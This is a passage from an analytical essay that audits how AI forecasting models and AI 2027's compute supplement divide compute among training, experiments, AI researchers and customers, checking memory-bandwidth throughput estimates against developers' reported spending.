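In this equation, α is a weight, as it is in Forethought's, but has a different value. The substitution parameter ρ has a median of about −0.155. Because ρ is below zero, extra coding labour helps less and less if experiment compute doesn't grow. Even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a finite factor, which the builders put between 2 and 201 (90% interval).

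Research taste multiplies the result:

dS/dt = S<sup>1−β</sup> × research taste × experiment throughput

A median human researcher has a taste of 1 and a top researcher 3.7, so the top researcher gets 3.7 times as much from the same experiments. AI's taste rises with effective compute, which is the training share multiplied by S. Better software and more training compute therefore produce AI that can do more coding tasks and choose better experiments, which completes the loop.

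In the AI Futures Model, the compute available to the feedback loop keeps growing. Kwa chose the compute path in METR's simpler model to approximate the AI Futures Model's path after 2030. Compute in his version grows 2.6 times a year until 2029 and about twofold in 2030, and the growth rate then declines to 1.25 times a year by 2058. The stock of compute therefore grows about 28-fold between the start of 2030 and the start of 2035. If the percentages stayed fixed, training, experiments and coders would each get about 28 times as much compute over that period, whereas they would get no more in Forethought's main simulation.

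The AI Futures Project first included experiment compute in this newer version. The model behind the timelines in *AI 2027* used labour as the only input to software progress. Its median date for a superhuman coder was January 2027, while the new model's is December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the difference to adding experiment compute, and about another year to slower projected growth in compute and staff.

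### Shares that nobody chose

The model divides the chips for automated coders optimally among coding tasks, but it never moves chips between coders, experiments and training.

A commenter on the announcement asked why the builders hadn't assumed that companies divide their compute optimally. One builder replied that they had expected this to matter less than other things, and that it wasn't clear what "optimal" should mean. If a company wanted the strongest possible model at the end of the year, it should use all of its compute for experiments until a particular date, then switch it all to training. The builder thought that schedule was unnatural because real companies don't work towards one final deadline.

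The same reply included a way to turn a training run into a share of the budget, assuming one large run a year:

training share = fraction of chips in the training cluster × fraction of the year the run lasts

Dean's figures for OpenAI in 2024 fit this formula. A four-month pre-training run on 100,000 of 250,000 chips uses 40% × 1/3, or about 13%, of the year's compute. Two companies could therefore use the same share of their compute for training but have very different largest models, if one ran a small cluster all year and the other ran a huge cluster for a few weeks.

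In a well-divided budget, moving one chip from AI coders to experiments would not change the pace of progress. The builder suggested testing whether the AI Futures Model meets that condition and guessed that it doesn't. If so, the model's fictional company could progress faster by dividing the same chips differently. Lifland makes a related adjustment in his own forecast, expecting a somewhat faster takeoff (the move from automated coding to superintelligence) than the model produces, partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

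The announcement quantifies only one share of the company's compute. A footnote defines an Automated Coder as AI that, running on 5% of the company's compute, could match its human coders working without AI help. That is close to Dean's 6% for research automation, but it covers less work. In Kwa's summary, research taste depends only on effective compute, so the model assigns no chips to AI that chooses experiments and sets research directions. It therefore leaves out the compute a company would use to run thousands of AI researchers debating what to try next.

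Customers aren't among the three shares either, although the AI Futures Project added revenue in a 2026 update as one way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The project fitted revenue to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. It notes that the fit ignores the percentage of compute that goes to serving customers. A company's revenue in this calculation could therefore grow tenfold without any increase in the compute it uses to serve them.

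The table compares where each use of compute appears in three models.

| | Forethought's main simulation | AI Futures Model, December 2025 | METR's simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Constant | Grows along a preset path | Grows along a preset path |
| Experiments | Constant | Fixed share | Same variable as total compute |
| Running AI researchers | Inside a constant | Fixed share, for coding only | Never a limit |
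| Training runs | No variable | Fixed share | Same variable as total compute |
| Customers | No variable | Not among the shares | No variable |

Kwa's model is the simplest of the three. It has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and these are its two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup> × S<sup>1−β</sup>

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

L is human labour, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, v is the speed of automation, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Humans concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do 90% of all the tasks, human effort on each of the others rises tenfold.

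C stands for research compute in the first equation and training compute in the second. Using the same variable for both works if each gets a constant share of total compute, because the equations' constants can absorb the shares, but it would fail if a developer moved chips from one use to the other. In effect, AI labour needs no compute in the model, because Kwa assumes that AI is always fast enough at its tasks that humans are the bottleneck.

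Changing the relative weight of labour and compute moves Kwa's median date for 99% automation only modestly, because both grow quickly. Changing how fast ideas get harder to find, or how quickly better AI leads to more automation, moves it much more.

### The simulated training run of 2026

In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, effective compute was training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If researchers found a method that doubled efficiency, the effective compute of the company's best AI doubled immediately.

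The AI Futures Project's 2026 update simulates the leading model's training run, so such improvements help only once a run that uses them has finished. This delay has a larger effect when software improves faster. Suppose a run takes three months and uses the methods available when it began. The finished model has about 84% of the effective compute that the older version of the AI Futures Model would have given it if software efficiency doubles every year, and one-eighth if it doubles every month.

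The delay therefore has little effect on a slow takeoff but a large effect on a fast one, so the change mainly makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The authors found a "somewhat slower takeoff" overall. One of them also allows, outside the model, for steps that must happen in sequence, by setting a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work in a quarter of the simulated futures.

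A company could shorten the delay by doing smaller, more frequent training runs, which use less compute per model, or by giving training more chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

The authors wanted the explicit run partly to estimate what happens if governments reduce the compute available for AI development. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 work on how to slow AI development, gives a best guess that cutting research and development compute tenfold would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

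Forethought's equations can serve as a rough check. Once AI does all the research, a tenfold cut in compute leaves a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth of the experiment compute. The main simulation applies λ to the whole research input, so progress slows by a factor of 10<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 4. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the initial speed-up applies λ only to the number of researchers working in parallel, not to experiment compute, which gives a slowdown of 10<sup>0.3</sup> × 10<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 6.3.

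Both answers fall within the interval in *Plan A*, and the second is very close to its best guess. The two versions give the same results when compute stays constant, as it does in Forethought's simulation. An auditor who changes the budget has to choose between them, because their results then differ.

### Models in which the shares move

An earlier model by Davidson made the division of compute explicit. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, he measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. He estimated that time from how much effective compute would have to increase between the two points and how fast it would grow. His best guess for the increase was 10,000-fold, and his median takeoff lasted about three years, which implies that effective compute would grow roughly twentyfold a year.

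The speed came from a simulation of the economy in which software research, chip research and spending on training runs all increased. The fractions of compute going to different uses were parameters that rose over time. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's shorter account, directs readers to an online version of the model where they can see and change these parameters.

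Raising the share of compute that goes to one use produces growth that can't last. If a developer raises the share of its chips used for its largest training run from 2% to 20%, the run becomes ten times as large without any new chips. After that, the share can grow at most another fivefold, to 100%. A model with constant shares leaves out both this temporary boost and the slowdown when it ends.

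Davidson's later work with Houlden drops this detail to examine software progress after full automation more closely. His 2023 model also covered chip research, rising investment and the period when AI can do only part of the research. With its original settings, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. According to the AI Futures Model's announcement, updating it for faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

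Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the whole economy, calculates the split between training and running AI systems instead of taking it as a parameter. One stock of effective compute supplies both, and a single imaginary planner divides it with the aim of making everyone as well off as possible, so the split changes as the economy does. A company has rivals to beat and investors to satisfy, so its budget could look quite different from the planner's.

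## Turning a share of compute into a number of AI researchers

To turn a share of compute into a workforce, the auditor converts it into a number of chips, then into memory bandwidth, the speed at which those chips can read their memory. Dividing the bandwidth by the amount of data a model must read for each token gives a number of copies working at a certain speed. Dean does this for the 6% of compute that OpenBrain uses for research automation, a share he capped to avoid a surplus of AI labour.

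For the last quarter of 2027, Dean uses his rounded figure of 1 million H100e and assumes it all comes from the in-house chip described earlier. Each chip can read 720 terabytes (TB) per second from memory and counts as 100 H100e, so OpenBrain has 10,000 of them for its AI researchers.

### Why memory bandwidth limits a running model

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the memory limit with a small model on a phone. The model's 8 billion parameters (weights) take up 4 GB at half a byte each, and the phone has to read them all to write each token. It reads about 77 GB per second, so it can write at most about 19 tokens per second, even with a faster processor.

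Data-centre chips have the same problem. A chip performs only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it reads. By Dean's figures, an H100 can perform about 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each parameter takes one byte and the chip runs a single copy of the model, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

Developers reduce this waste by running copies in batches, because one reading of the weights serves the whole batch. Yuan and Long (*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, 2026) calculate that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users before its arithmetic units are fully busy. But each copy has its own record of the text so far, and the chip has to read every record separately. In a larger batch, the chip has more to read before each copy gets its next token, which slows every copy down.

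Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, combines the two limits:

time per token = the longer of (bytes to read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations needed ÷ operations per second)

Erdil then adds the time that chips spend exchanging data when they share a model. Dean calculates only the memory part.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Dean works out two extreme ways to use 1,000 of the in-house chips, both with a 10-trillion-parameter model. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 5 TB. He assumes each copy keeps a record of 20,000 tokens, which takes up 25 GB.

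To run as many copies as possible, OpenBrain would load the model separately onto each chip. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory. The weights and a small reserve leave 11 TB for records, enough for 440 copies. To run copies as fast as possible, OpenBrain would spread one loaded model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them.

| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per loaded model | 1 | 10 |
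| Copies per loaded model | 440 | 10 |
| Memory read for each token step | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Bandwidth available | 720 TB per second | 7,200 TB per second |
| Speed of each copy (tokens per second) | 45 | 1,350 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total output (tokens per second) | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

The slow copies produce about 15 times as many tokens in total, because hundreds of them share each reading of the weights. The fast copies are better for work in which each step depends on the last. If finding a bug takes a million tokens of step-by-step reasoning, a fast copy needs about 12 minutes and a slow one about six hours. Adding more slow copies would not shorten that time.

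Neither extreme can be assumed correct. A 10-trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion operations per token, so 440 copies on one chip, each writing 45 tokens per second, need about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. That is four times the chip's speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that defines an H100e. The chip could just reach that rate in 4-bit arithmetic if its speed doubled each time the precision halved and it ran at full capacity all the time. A mixture-of-experts model would need fewer operations because it activates only some of its parameters for each token.

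The memory figures are also inconsistent. In a footnote, Dean describes the chip as having 360 memory stacks of 24 GB each, which comes to 8.6 TB, not 17.8 TB. That would leave room for only about 70 copies per chip.

For the fast extreme of 1,350 tokens per second, or 0.74 milliseconds per token, Dean assumes that the connections between chips cause no delay. In Erdil's simplest model, chips that split a language model between them exchange data four times per layer, so Dean's 250-layer language model would need 1,000 exchanges per token. With the delays Erdil assumes for H100s, those exchanges take about 4.3 milliseconds on ten chips, which would cut the speed to about 200 tokens per second. Getting close to 1,350 would require connections many times faster.

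### The results for each quarter

Dean guesses that OpenBrain would value the speed and number of AI copies about equally, so he chooses points between the extremes. The last two columns below show his number of copies multiplied by their speed.

| Quarter of 2027 | In-house chips | Model size (parameters) | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
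| Q1 | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 6 trillion |
| Q2 | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million | 10 trillion |
| Q3 | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million | 16 trillion |
| Q4 | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million | 22 trillion |

The last row gives the output to use when estimating how much of the same chips' capacity any other work, including forecasting, would take. Without rounding 0.9 million H100e up to 1 million, that output would be about 20 trillion tokens per day.

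Dean doesn't publish the formula behind these points, but they fit a simple setup in which 1,000 loaded models share the chips equally. In the first quarter, each model has four chips and 300 copies:

speed = (4 × 720 TB per second) / (5 TB of weights + 300 × 0.025 TB of records) ≈ 230 tokens per second

The same formula gives 288 for the second quarter, about 380 for the third and 450 for the fourth, all close to his figures.

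*LIMINAL* (2025), a study of limits on model speed, estimates that systems with the memory available at the time level off at about 750 tokens per second per user on a 405-billion-parameter model. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of model size, so a 2-trillion-parameter model would reach about 340 and a 10-trillion-parameter one about 150. Dean's speeds are higher, but his chips have more bandwidth. His fourth-quarter figure is therefore more plausible than his first-quarter one.

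### If the model stays at 10 trillion parameters

Dean derives his starting model size from training compute. He expects Agent-2's training run to be about 1,000 times as large as GPT-4's, so he multiplies an estimate of 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o by the square root of 1,000. That gives 6.3 trillion, which he rounds up to 10 trillion.

In his scenario, the model then shrinks to 2 trillion parameters by December while improving from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. He expects AI researchers to find much more efficient algorithms and use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the abilities of a larger one. He also guesses that the human brain is comparable to a model of about 1 trillion parameters, so 2 trillion seems large enough to him.

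With the model left at 10 trillion parameters, the fourth-quarter calculation becomes

speed = (10 × 720) / (5 + 600 × 0.025) = 360 tokens per second

Total output falls to 216 million tokens per second, or about 19 trillion a day. Using a model five times as large reduces OpenBrain's output by only about a sixth, because the records of 600 copies take up 15 TB, while the weights take up 1 TB for the smaller model and 5 TB for the larger one.

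But Dean's method doesn't count arithmetic. Generating one token for each of 600 copies would take 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, and ten chips can perform about 10<sup>18</sup> per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That allows 83 tokens per second per copy, or about 4 trillion a day in total. With 4-bit arithmetic at four times the speed, the limit would be about 330 tokens per second per copy. The shrinking model therefore matters mainly because it reduces the arithmetic.

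In another way, his assumption is cautious. The formula fits his figures only if each copy's record stays at 25 GB, although a smaller model would normally keep smaller records. If the records shrank to a half to a third of that size, memory would allow roughly 850 to 1,200 tokens per second, and arithmetic would again become the limit.

### Special chips and idle time

The in-house chip has twice as much bandwidth per H100e as an H100. If OpenBrain used chips with the H100's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic, the same 6% would run each copy at about half the speed. The in-house chip is plausible. In 8-bit arithmetic, it would perform about 280 operations per byte it reads, against 412 for Nvidia's H200, which has the most bandwidth relative to arithmetic of the data-centre GPUs that Yuan and Long compared.

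Dean's assumptions about the specialised chip's price and timing are bolder. He assumes each chip costs $600,000, so 10,000 would cost $6 billion. Getting the same bandwidth from the R200 Ultra, which he expects Nvidia to sell in 2027, would cost about $38 billion at his price of $100,000 per chip. He also assumes that 4,000 in-house chips will be in use in the first quarter of 2027, although he expects companies to automate the design of specialised chips only during that year.

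Dean also assumes that the chips always read memory at their peak speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that, when serving small models to one user at a time, an H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth and the cheaper L4 reached 81%. The study attributes the H100's shortfall to delays while the main processor launches each piece of work. Those delays would probably matter less for a huge model, where each step takes longer, so 27% is likely too low for OpenBrain.

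Writing 258 million tokens per second with a 2-trillion-parameter model would take slightly more than the entire 16-bit capacity of OpenBrain's chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses 20–25% of the 16-bit capacity of its own large clusters, according to Yuan and Long. Lower-precision arithmetic could close some of the gap. Elsewhere in the supplement, Dean assumes that chips achieve 30% of their peak overall, and only 10% when serving customers in 2024, but he applies no discount to the chips running the AI researchers.

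The table changes one assumption at a time for the fourth quarter, with 600,000 copies in every case.

| Assumption changed | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per day, total |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dean's figures) | 430 | 22 trillion |
| Model stays at 10 trillion parameters, memory limit only | 360 | 19 trillion |
| Model stays at 10 trillion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 83 | 4 trillion |
| Ordinary chips with half the bandwidth | 215 | 11 trillion |
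| Chips reach 27% of peak bandwidth | 116 | 6 trillion |

Some of these reductions would compound. Ordinary chips at 27% of their peak would produce about 3 trillion tokens a day. The calculation also covers only writing, but AI researchers would use some of the chips' time to read code, papers and experiment logs.

### Copies and people

*AI 2027* gives different numbers of copies for the same share of compute. The AI Futures Project equates human thinking speed with about ten words per second, and the table below counts a word as one token.

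| Period | In the story | In the supplement's table |
|---|---|---|
| March / Q1 2027 | 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed (60 million tokens per second) | 300,000 copies (69 million) |
| June / Q2 2027 | 250,000 copies, no exact speed | 400,000 copies (116 million) |
| September / Q3 2027 | 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed (150 million) | 500,000 copies (180 million) |

The story has fewer but faster copies than Dean does, and their total output is within about 20% of Dean's where the story gives speeds. A chart beside the June events also shows 300,000 copies, but at the speed the story gives for September.

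The supplement's summary is harder to reconcile with Dean's table. In the summary, he has OpenBrain running about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, also on 6% of its compute. That would be 500 million tokens per second, nearly twice the output in the table. An auditor should use the table because its figures are derived from the chips.

A copy is also not equivalent to a person. In March 2027 of the story, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or four copies per coder. In a footnote, however, the AI Futures Project gives the average as roughly eight, since a coder may consist of a main model that hands parts of its task to others. At that rate, the same copies would match only about 25,000 of these coders.

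Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* divides tokens per day by the tokens in a working day instead of counting copies. At human thinking speed, eight hours of work is about 240,000 tokens. But GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that took people an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a working day. Dean's 22 trillion tokens would therefore equal about 93 million workers based on human thinking speed, but only 3 million to 28 million based on GPT-5's token use. Models as capable as those in the story might need far fewer tokens for the same work.

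Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI generated about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, using about 480,000 H100e. Dean's 1 million H100e produce only slightly more tokens, but they run a much larger model than GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimated to have 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters. Measured as tokens multiplied by active parameters, each of Dean's H100e does roughly 4 to 20 times as much work as each of OpenAI's. His special chips and low-precision arithmetic could account for part of that difference, and the rest depends on his assumption that the chips are never idle.

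## Checking the shares against what developers spend

Dean's budget starts with 2024, so readers can compare its first column with OpenAI's spending on compute that year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion, with $5 billion going to research and training and roughly $2 billion to inference (running finished models, mostly for customers). Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Dean allocates 40% of compute to training runs and 4% to research experiments, which at first looks like the reverse of OpenAI's split.

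### OpenAI's compute bill for 2024

The estimate comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was amortised, meaning that the cost was spread over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion is one year's share of a larger sum. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two together.

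The shares depend on the guess about amortisation. If OpenAI spreads the cost over two years, inference is 26% of a $6.8 billion bill. If it spreads the cost over four years, research compute was $4 billion, the bill rises to $8.8 billion and inference falls to 20%. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, inference rises to 31%.

OpenAI rented nearly all its chips in 2024, so its compute bill covers nearly all the compute it controlled. The bill leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products, and the figure for the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. OpenAI was losing a lot of money, which fits a bill of that size.

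For the final training runs, Epoch AI worked from the hardware. It estimated that GPT-4.5, the largest model in the group, trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.10 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, which include GPT-4o and the first reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million. Using the top of all three ranges would raise its cost to about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

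### Why the two accounts of 2024 differ

The $500 million is about 7% of the whole bill, compared with Dean's 40% for training runs. Most of that gap comes from different definitions. Epoch AI counts trial runs, failed runs and unreleased models as exploration, while Dean would count most of them as training.

Of his 40%, the pre-training run he describes takes 13 points and post-training takes 8, which leaves about 18 that he doesn't itemise.

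The two estimates for the big pre-training run differ only mildly. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 gives about 8% of the chip time Dean assumes for the year, compared with his 13%. Dean assumes a cluster size at the top of Epoch AI's range and a duration near the middle.

The estimates for post-training are harder to reconcile. If chips achieve 30% of their peak, as Dean assumes, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in two and a half months. Epoch AI assumes that each of OpenAI's reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the model it was built on. For a model built on GPT-4o, the top of that range is about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so Dean's figure is 13 times as large. Either the two figures again differ in what they count, because OpenAI may have repeated its post-training many times before it found a version worth releasing,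 or Dean's figure is too high.

About five of the 33 points therefore come from a disagreement about the size of one run. The other 28 come from work that Dean calls training and Epoch AI would call exploration, if OpenAI did that work at all.

The categories in the investor documents are broader than Epoch AI's final runs and fit Dean's column better. The table pairs them with his rows, but the pairing is a guess because OpenAI's definitions aren't public.

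| Dean's rows | Dean's share, 2024 | Category in the investor documents | Share of $6.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | Training, $3 billion | 44% |
| Synthetic data, experiments and research automation | 25% | Research, $2 billion | 29% |
| External deployment and monitoring | 35% | Inference, $1.8 billion | 26% |

No row differs by more than nine points. This is only modest support for Dean, who may have relied on the same press reports.

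The choice of definition matters more for the later columns. In Dean's table, experiment compute grows 525-fold between 2024 and late 2027. If the 28% of compute that went to exploratory training also counts as experiments, OpenAI was already using 32% of its compute on experiments in 2024, or about 80,000 chips. The increase is then 66-fold, close to the 60-fold growth of the whole stock. Counting the same proportion of the 2027 training row as exploration raises the increase to about 90-fold. Either way, experiment compute grows far less than in his table, and an experiment share of 35% would be close to OpenAI's share in 2024.

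### Final training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 is only one case, and the evidence for it is second-hand. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of the models each company released.

| Developer | Period | Research and training compute | Share for final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
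|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Since a company pays for a model's development months before releasing it, Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. They divided the number of operations in each training run by the speed chips achieve in practice, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

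The figure for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is estimated at anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is somewhat too low, because Hailuo's cost could be removed from the final runs but not from the research spending.

They also give two different ranges for the speed of chips during reinforcement learning (post-training in which a model practises tasks and the software rewards its successes). They assume 5% to 20% of peak speed in the main text, but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Halving the assumed speed doubles the estimated cost of a run, so the choice matters for any model that relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

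Denain and Wu also tested whether companies behind the frontier spend less on exploration, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this pattern. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion, since they have only three companies and wide error ranges. OpenAI remains the closest comparison for a scenario about the leading developer.

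All these figures are shares of spending, not of computing operations. If OpenAI's exploratory work used its chips half as efficiently as its final training runs did, the final runs would still account for only about 18% of the operations in research and training, compared with 10% of the spending.

None of this evidence separates experiments from synthetic data or from AI systems doing research. Denain and Wu's comparison supports the claim that exploration takes most of a developer's research compute, but it can't confirm how Dean divides that compute.

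### Chips and their uses at five developers

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. The last column below gives what Epoch has published about how developers divided their compute in 2025.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range | Division by use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | About half research and training, half inference |
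| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Perhaps 1 million H100e for research and training |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Most spending on research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | No estimate |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | No estimate |

The totals are most reliable for OpenAI, which disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from these figures. It assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix that Nvidia sold, after a delay for installation, and divides the added power by what each type of chip draws in a server. Epoch AI then checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending. The two methods give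 similar totals for the end of 2025, 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100 equivalents, but differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

The other totals rest on weaker evidence. The Anthropic total comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported compute bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in 2025 could explain the difference. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI had to guess what share of the parent company's chips each lab uses, and it calls the Meta figure "pretty rough".

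SpaceXAI is hard to fit into a table like Dean's, which has no row for renting chips to a competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, or roughly half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. Renting out chips is another use of compute that a developer can weigh against its own research.

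Dean's totals are close to these data. His averages are 250,000 H100e in 2024 and 1 million in 2025, while the midpoints between Epoch AI's estimates for the start and end of each year are 245,000 and about 1.06 million. His costs for the two years are $6 billion and $16 billion, compared with the reported $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion.

His division of that compute fits less well after 2024. He expected the share for customers to stay near a third in 2025 and fall to 28% in 2026. Instead, inference rose to about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Spending on research and training grew from about $5 billion to $8 billion, while spending on inference grew from $1.8 billion to about $8.3 billion.

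If Dean's other rows kept their combined share of about 65%, OpenAI had roughly a quarter less compute for research and training in 2025 than he assumed. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on chips that Epoch AI estimates at up to 25% of OpenAI's own stock. Including them would widen the gap, raising the share for inference to as much as 60%. Anthropic's total already includes such chips because Anthropic pays for them, so the two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable.

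Within research and training, the evidence for 2025 supports the direction of Dean's forecast. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's even though OpenAI's research budget had grown, which left more for exploration. OpenAI had found that more post-training on a smaller model gave better results for the same compute, but it needed many experiments to work out how to scale up post-training. Dean likewise has OpenBrain improve an existing model through 2027 instead of pre-training a larger one. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5.

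### Anthropic's 2026 filings

Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Anthropic filed to list in October 2026 and amended the filing on November 2. According to the research firm Sacra, the filing shows a compute and infrastructure expense of $9.9 billion for the third quarter and $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, more than four times the figure for the same months of 2025.

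That expense covers more than serving customers, and splitting it requires knowing what it costs Anthropic to answer a request. Epoch AI considered gross margins of 40% to 80% for Anthropic in 2025, so serving customers would cost 20% to 60% of revenue. On third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, that is $3.4 billion to $10.2 billion. The lower figure would leave two-thirds of the compute bill for research and training, but the higher one exceeds the entire bill.

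In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) object that Anthropic reports neither how many tokens its models process for customers nor what each token costs to process. Multiplying the two would give the cost of inference, and subtracting that from total compute spending would give a fair estimate of spending on research and training. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require both figures, just as it requires oil producers to report how many barrels they produce and the average cost of each.

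Price differences also make it hard to convert shares of spending into shares of chips. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments. The company says this compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, so Anthropic got fewer chips per dollar for about half of its compute spending that quarter. If it rented the more expensive chips mainly to meet customer demand, customers' share of spending would be larger than their share of chips.

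Anthropic is also starting to lease equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly compare these leases to an oil company's investment in a new well, whose cost is spread over time. By contrast, Anthropic records rented cloud capacity as an expense when it becomes available. Its recorded expense will therefore be a less reliable guide to the compute it uses in a given year.

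The filing does show how little a developer can change its total in the short run. Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so within a given year it mainly decides how to divide the chips that arrive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of roughly $50 billion for 2026 in testimony, but that is also a total with no breakdown by use.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend on AI

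One row of Dean's table can be checked from the other direction, by starting with what each researcher uses. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company put its median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over a year, that comes to

$2,400 × 365 days × 1,000 researchers ≈ $0.88 billion

or 1.8% of a $50 billion compute budget. Dean's share for research automation in 2026 is 4%, which would be $2 billion.

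At a rental price of about $2 an hour, the same $2,400 pays for 50 H100s running all day. For 2024, Dean assumed about one H100 per OpenAI employee. Even if half of the list price is profit, a median researcher in late 2026 has about 25 times that much compute for AI assistance.

The 1.8% rests on several assumptions, and the table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost per year | Share of $50 billion |
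|---|---|---|
| None: 1,000 researchers at the median, every day, at list price | $0.88 billion | 1.8% |
| Researchers use AI on 250 working days a year | $0.60 billion | 1.2% |
| The compute costs OpenAI half the list price | $0.44 billion | 0.9% |
| One researcher in ten uses $23,000 a day | $1.63 billion | 3.3% |
| OpenAI has 2,300 researchers | $2.0 billion | 4.0% |
| Use per researcher doubles twice | $3.5 billion | 7.0% |

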